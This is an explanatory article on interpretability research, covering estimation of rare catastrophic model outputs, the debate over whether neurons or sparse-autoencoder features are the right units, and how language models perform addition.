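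This could save a lot of computation. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. The result is correct only if the conditions are independent, so the method requires an understanding of the model's structure. The estimate also covers only the inputs that the testers thought to include, as in other kinds of safety testing.

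### Estimating rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose a particular token to stand in for a catastrophe and asked how often the model would rank it first as the next token. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as Python code, Spanish words and capital letters.

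Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random sequences. For each model and kind of input, they selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss a chosen token entirely.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which means sampling from a different distribution, in which the chosen token is more likely to come first, and correcting for the change. If a hit is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. One method adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other changed sequences one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that work together.

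Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, split each of the model's final activation vectors into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoided the need to go through them all. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. The last method, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit.

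Both kinds of importance sampling, which search for inputs, were more accurate than the methods that model activations. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, while the bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because searching for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability. They also acknowledge that their test was unrealistic, because each input token was independent of the others and a single dangerous output token would be easy to block.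 Real catastrophes would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the results depend partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that does not need this adjustment.

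They also proposed a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a collection of activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, copies them with slight variations, and repeats the process with a stricter limit. If one in ten vectors passes each of eight stages, the estimated probability is one in 100 million. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it usually overestimates. That bias may be acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

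Both of these methods fall far short of explaining the model. They use only its last layer and rely on sampled activations, so they don't show why the chosen token sometimes comes first.

### Random networks first

After the language-model experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. One of its first successes in 2025 was to estimate the probability that all the neurons in a single random layer are active at once.

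*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to several layers. Its algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks the average of each neuron and how pairs of neurons vary together, then adds corrections for larger groups. These statistics are called cumulants.

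For networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, the team proved that the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of ε, if ε is small enough, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the team made no serious attempt to optimise them.

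The advantage is greater for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any event less likely than about one in 5,695.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why this does not yet work for trained networks. In a wide random network, the activations nearly follow a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. Training can make particular combinations of many neurons important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as advice updated at every training step. If that works, training a model against the estimate, as ARC plans, could reduce the risk of a catastrophe that never appeared in the training examples.

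Even random networks are difficult when they have many layers. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's networks had 32 layers in the first phase and 16 wider layers in the second, which closed in October 2026.

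### The 432-parameter challenge

The 432-parameter network is tiny by comparison, but unlike the random networks, it has learned structure and uses the same weights at every step. Both differences make estimation harder. ARC expects that reusing weights makes even random recurrent networks much harder to estimate than ordinary ones. ARC's challenge is to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same computation. A good method should also work on five similar networks in the collection.

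Several people tried to explain the network in the comments on ARC's post. One reader found a simple formula that predicts the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 almost perfectly from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader had not examined the other neurons in detail and could not say how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

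Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network was 100% accurate if every number except the largest two was set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference from the other numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so explaining only a few neurons can't be enough. Keane later showed that once we know which neurons are active at each step, we can combine all the steps into a single linear calculation and analyse it with standard methods.

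Neither reader produced an estimate of the network's accuracy. A reply to Keane pointed out that producing one would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. As of early December 2026, no published method appears to have met the challenge.

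## Neurons or learned features: the dispute over the units of description

The 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, so ARC and its readers could examine each one, but a large language model can have more than a million. To describe such a model by its features, researchers need units that they can label individually and that keep their meaning from one input to the next. By 2023 many researchers had decided that neurons, the obvious choice, mix unrelated things, and were training sparse autoencoders to find better units. In 2026 several groups reopened the question of whether neurons are suitable units.

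### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to unrelated things, is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat or car" is of little use because it doesn't identify what is in the picture. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

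The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, including dog, apple and heart. Suppose the five directions are spaced 72° apart around a circle and activations can be negative, as they can in many language models. A dog then produces the activations (1, 0), an apple (0.31, 0.95) and a heart (−0.81, 0.59).

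A later layer can check for an apple by multiplying the two activations by 0.31 and 0.95 and adding the results. This gives 1 for an apple, 0.31 for a dog or a heart, and −0.81 for the other two concepts, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the apples. But if the input contains both a dog and a heart, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59) and the check gives 0.62, so the layer wrongly detects an apple.

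Such errors are rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is present in only a few inputs. If dogs and hearts each appear independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in one input in 10,000. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives this as the reason a network can overlap its features without performing worse.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. For example, a network may have no more features than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with the neurons. If a dog produces activations of (0.71, 0.71) in two neurons and a car produces (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both. The two directions are at right angles, so a later layer can still tell dogs from cars without interference.

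### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does use superposition, its neurons are the wrong units and researchers have to recover the directions some other way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train on the activations of the model they are studying. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which it learns during training. In simplified form:

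f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

Here x is the activation vector, and f is the list of feature activations, most of which should be zero. The columns of D are the learned directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features.

In the two-neuron example, x is (0.31, 0.95) when the input contains an apple. The encoder of an SAE that has already learned the five directions compares x with each of them, which gives 1 for apple, 0.31 for dog and heart, and −0.81 for the other two. If it then multiplies these numbers by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, apple stays at 1 and the rest fall below zero, so ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder multiplies the apple direction by 1 and gets x back.

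The reconstruction term alone would not lead to this answer, because 1.62 times the dog direction plus 1.62 times the heart direction also gives (0.31, 0.95). With λ = 0.1, the possible descriptions cost:

| Features used | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog at 1.62 and heart at 1.62 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Apple at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Apple at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

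The sparsity term favours the apple. It also makes the SAE slightly underestimate how strongly the apple is present, since 0.95 incurs a smaller penalty than 1. One way to avoid this is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used SAEs of this type in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has numbers, with only 32 active at a time.

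A preference for few features can lead to a wrong description. When a dog and a heart are both present, the correct description has a penalty of 0.2, but "apple at 0.62" reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 0.062. The SAE would therefore indicate an apple, as the later layer did.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites related faults in SAEs trained on language models as reasons to look for an alternative. One concept may split into several features. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for animals is inactive on dogs because a dog feature activates instead. The SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations is never exact, so a circuit made of SAE features needs an extra "error" part that nobody can interpret.

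### Testing a description of a feature

Training an SAE produces unlabelled directions. To name a feature, researchers usually collect passages on which it is highly active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test whether the resulting description predicts when the feature is active. In a detection test, a language model reads the description and picks the passages that should activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. In a simulation test, it predicts the activation at every token, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real values.

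All these tests concern when a feature is active. A feature can pass them without affecting the output, like a carry that no later layer uses. Ablation and steering test for effects. Steering means raising a feature's activation, or adding its direction to the residual stream, to see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Strong steering can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so a clear effect doesn't show that the feature plays the same part in ordinary text.

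To test a whole set of features at once, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction ÷ rise in loss with all activations set to zero)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 1.5, rises to 2.0 with the reconstruction and to 11.5 with zeros. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. This high score is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a series of short posts, instead converts the losses into training compute. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer typically made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth,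 or even a hundredth, of the compute. The conversion relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve for a model is hard. Nanda also thought SAEs could be useful despite poor reconstructions.

Heap and colleagues found a more basic problem with the description tests. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, yet in many settings its SAE features got fuzzing scores close to those of the trained model's features. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no token had a stable meaning, and scores fell almost to chance.

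The comparison suggests that some of the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a language model can describe the feature correctly, but the description concerns the input rather than anything the network learned.

The number of different tokens that activate a feature does distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as would be expected if they became more abstract, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The ordinary scores also differed for small models, but the difference disappeared as the models grew. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts so badly that there is no performance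 to recover.

### Small circuits made of neurons

These faults matter more because there is a better alternative. Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons on a task that is easy to score. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, is given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". For each neuron, the team took the difference between its activations on "The parents" and "The parent", and multiplied it by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the choice of verb. The highest-scoring neurons formed the circuit.

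They then replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference remained. If the model's logit for "are" is normally 4 higher than for "is", and this difference drops to 0 when every neuron is at its average but is 3.8 when only the circuit's neurons keep their activations, the score is 0.95. The team calls this score faithfulness, but it measures only behavioural faithfulness. They also averaged only the circuit's neurons, which should leave a score near 0.

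About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. SAE features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons measured the MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times as large. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the rest of the SAEs' advantage.

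A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because a hundred neurons can control an answer without any of them having a clear meaning. The task is also narrow, since the paired inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The circuit therefore explains why the model chooses "are" over "is", but not why it expects a verb.

### Are most neurons legible?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped describe the original polysemantic neurons. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread them.

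Part of the evidence comes from Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original network was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks combined unrelated features when they ran out of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures.

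Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Explanations like this need testing, because one can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. If this explanation is right, V shapes should activate the neuron even in pictures without cats or cars.

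According to Cammarata, most neurons in language models that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs developed by expanding what they detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Neurons in current language models can take positive or negative values, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found only about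 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Better tools account for some of this change. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". But Cammarata notes that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and warns against treating the number as precise.

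The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So a description of the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe, should cover most of what these neurons do.

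Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and tested these in three ways:

- A language model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- The team removed a neuron's activations and substituted values predicted from its description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.
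- The agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest evidence, because a vague description can be enough to tell relevant passages from random ones. The second is more convincing, because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. The paper also reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

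The 92.2% figure comes from a single model and excludes the "shared expert", a group of neurons that runs on every token. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counted these neurons as well and found that the model then needed 12% of its active neurons to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The reply also tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Within each of four model families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Google Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are compatible with the finding that 100 neurons control the choice between "is" and "are", because they cover the neurons a model needs to make all its predictions nearly as well as before. Even if every neuron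 had a perfect label, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would have to mention hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Reading what a neuron contributes

A neuron can be active in unrelated contexts and still do the same thing in all of them, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at the neuron's output. Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector. When the neuron is active, the layer multiplies this vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

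To put the vector into words, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. A simpler method would compare the vector directly with the vectors that the model uses to score tokens at the end. That ignores what the layers in between do to it. The J-lens estimates their effect from small changes. For each layer, researchers calculate how a slight change to the residual stream there would change the final residual stream, and average the answer over many positions in many texts. This gives a matrix J for the layer, and the reading of a vector v is:

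token scores = U × norm(J v)

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation step, and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0), and the later layers on average turn it into (0.2, 0.9). If the token "Mary" has the vector (1, 0) and "John" has (0, 1), comparing the neuron's output directly with the token vectors would favour "Mary", but the J-lens gives "John" the higher score, 0.9 against 0.2 before normalisation.

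One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the model's output. It is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although it has a single function when judged by its output. An automated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. When the model recalls a fact, it usually uses many neurons, but most represent related concepts. A second post by Shone and Dunlap uses neurons for safety tasks such as detecting harmful text.

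The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which averages over contexts and so can miss an effect that occurs only in some of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. The lens also represents everything as a list of tokens, which suits a name like "John" better than a rule of grammar. Anthropic notes that the patterns the lens brings out are not involved in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently and using correct grammar.

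### What the critics dispute

The summary of the MIT Technology Review article also reports three critical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

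Potts was responding to the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis. Measurements in the papers that followed in November answer part of the complaint. Hilton's objection is harder to meet, because Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that someone can label, and labels alone did not let ARC estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

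Another objection concerns the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated. A description that works on familiar text may fail on nonsense, on prompts that teach the model a new pattern, or on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). As a standard, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The objection applies equally to SAE features, whose descriptions also come from the passages that researchers happened to collect.

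There is also some direct evidence against using neurons as the units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image-recognition network AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. This shows that neurons are not the best units for every network, but the result may not carry over to current language models, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and Cammarata blames old architectures for much of the mess in early networks.

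### From labelled parts to a computation

Even if every neuron had a correct label, we would still need to know how the neurons work together. For example, three neurons might represent "large", "grey" and "animal". A later layer might add up their effects separately, or it might respond only when all three are active, which would make it a detector for elephants. The labels are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to examine the weights that connect the neurons or change several activations at once.

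In the networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, for example, two teams described the individual neurons correctly and still disagreed about the algorithm. The same problem is far larger in a language model, where 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the neurons' labels don't show which ones do.

Labels for neurons also leave out attention. To choose "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", the model needs the information that "athlete" is singular, and only attention can move that information to the end of the phrase.

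Tracing can fill in some of these connections. Arora and colleagues traced how a model answers questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Their method starts from particular prompts, as do the attribution graphs that other researchers build from learned features. It can show that the model worked out the state on the way to the capital for those questions, but researchers have to check separately whether the same neurons do this for other questions.

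## Arithmetic in language models: between an algorithm and a table

Arithmetic is a good test of how labelled parts work together, because researchers can run a language model on every sum in a range and record when each neuron or feature is active. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into two camps, one holding that language models add with an algorithm and the other that they match patterns. Both camps drew their conclusions from largely the same models.

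### Rules that each narrow down the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. It used problems that the model answers correctly and in which each number is a single token, which allows numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (Nikankin et al., 2024) first uses interchange interventions to find the components that contribute to the model's answer. A layer or attention head contributes if copying its output from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68 makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. With only this circuit intact and every other component's output set to its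 average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to results with a particular remainder, or to a first number in a certain range. The team calls each of these patterns a heuristic. They counted a neuron as following a heuristic if more than 60% of the problems that activated it most were ones the heuristic predicted, and 91% of the important neurons met this threshold.

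None of these rules is enough to give the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose that 226 − 68 activates three neurons, and each adds 1 to the logits of the results it favours:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer wins although no neuron represents 158. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, with different strengths.

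The team tested this account with two ablations. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. They then worked out which rules should apply to individual problems and removed neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. The second test is more convincing because the team could predict from the problem alone which neurons mattered.

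The account explains the model's errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it gets wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. Errors can arise this way, but the difference is too small to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

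A list of rules also doesn't show how the model combines the two numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about the result, so earlier parts of the model must already have combined the numbers.

### Tracing one answer through a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method for finding such intermediate steps and applied it to the company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

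The method starts with a transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it therefore replaces a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits, and found them at least as interpretable as sparse autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

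Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(Wₖ × residual stream at layer k)

predicted MLP output at layer m = sum over all layers k ≤ m of (Dₖₘ × features at layer k)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and Dₖₘ contains the directions that features from layer k add at layer m. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

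Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The best one for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude very easy predictions. For any single prompt, the team therefore adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token position, and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original output, so the match doesn't show that the copy reaches the answer in the same way.

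Next, the team draws an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. Each connection has a strength:

contribution of one feature to another = activation of the first × weight between them

For example, if a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, it contributes 1. If "ends in 9" contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.3, the later feature receives 2.8 in total. Nobody can trace the 0.3 further back, because error nodes have no inputs. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the team removes about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They also group similar features by hand.

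The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the team changes a feature's activation, inserts the changed contribution into the original model and checks whether later features and the output respond as predicted. Across pairs of features, the graph's predictions and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions get much worse over many layers because errors accumulate. The graphs also show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why.

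### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One leads from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a feature for that pair of last digits, and then to "the sum ends in 5". The other leads from features for the approximate size of each number to "the sum is about 92". The paths then combine to give 95. For instance, if "about 92" means anything from 88 to 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

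The pair features work like entries in a table of the 100 single-digit sums, and the model uses this table for one step of a longer procedure. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate of about 92 already allows for the carry. When Anthropic researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carry.

A simple argument shows why the model needs features for pairs. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives a sum g(a) + h(b), where one part depends on a and the other on b. Suppose it should be active whenever a + b = 5. Then g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) must both be positive. But

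[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so at least one of the sums on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To detect every sum of 5 and nothing else, the model needs an intermediate step that picks out particular pairs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size left the last-digit path almost unchanged. These results support the claim that there are two separate paths, but they don't establish an exact rule for combining them.

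Ameisen and colleagues checked whether the same structure exists beyond this one sum by examining the weights between features active on two-digit additions. The features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, for example, both feed the feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers describe the result as a graph of heuristics rather than a bag of them, because some rules supply the inputs to others.

The pair feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Anthropic researchers found it active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, where it helped predict the year 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59 =" would not explain this.

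### Does the table belong to the model or the transcoder?

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained transcoders to imitate a neural network. In one test, 5% of the training examples were the same list, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that list, although the original network has no special response to it. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for three. On unfamiliar inputs, the transcoder may give different results from the original network.

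Some of the table entries found in Haiku could in principle have the same origin. The experiments on the original model make this less likely for the main features, but those experiments were coarse and often changed several features at once. Searching for similar units among a model's own neurons would avoid this problem because it doesn't involve a transcoder.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do use an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent a single number a. They found that nine quantities describe most of what matters for addition:

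a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity gives the number's size. The others place it on four circles, one for each period T. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the representation a generalised helix.

To test the helix model, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with values calculated from the helix. Inserting the real activations for the correct number into a run with a different number raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Values from the helix raised it by 7.21, and values from the nine directions along which activations vary most raised it by 6.13.

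Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then add the angles, as small networks do in the clock algorithm for modular addition. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°. The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95.

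In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Formulas based on the helix, fitted to the inputs of individual neurons, preserved about 75% of the performance of the real values.

They could not find the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles, and they acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use. So the evidence is strong for what the model represents before and after the addition, but weak for the operation in between, where Ameisen and colleagues found table entries.

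Periodic patterns alone would be even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including newer models such as GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The patterns also appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. If round numbers are more common, the frequencies in such a list peak every ten numbers, but a number's frequency doesn't indicate whether it ends in 3 or 7.

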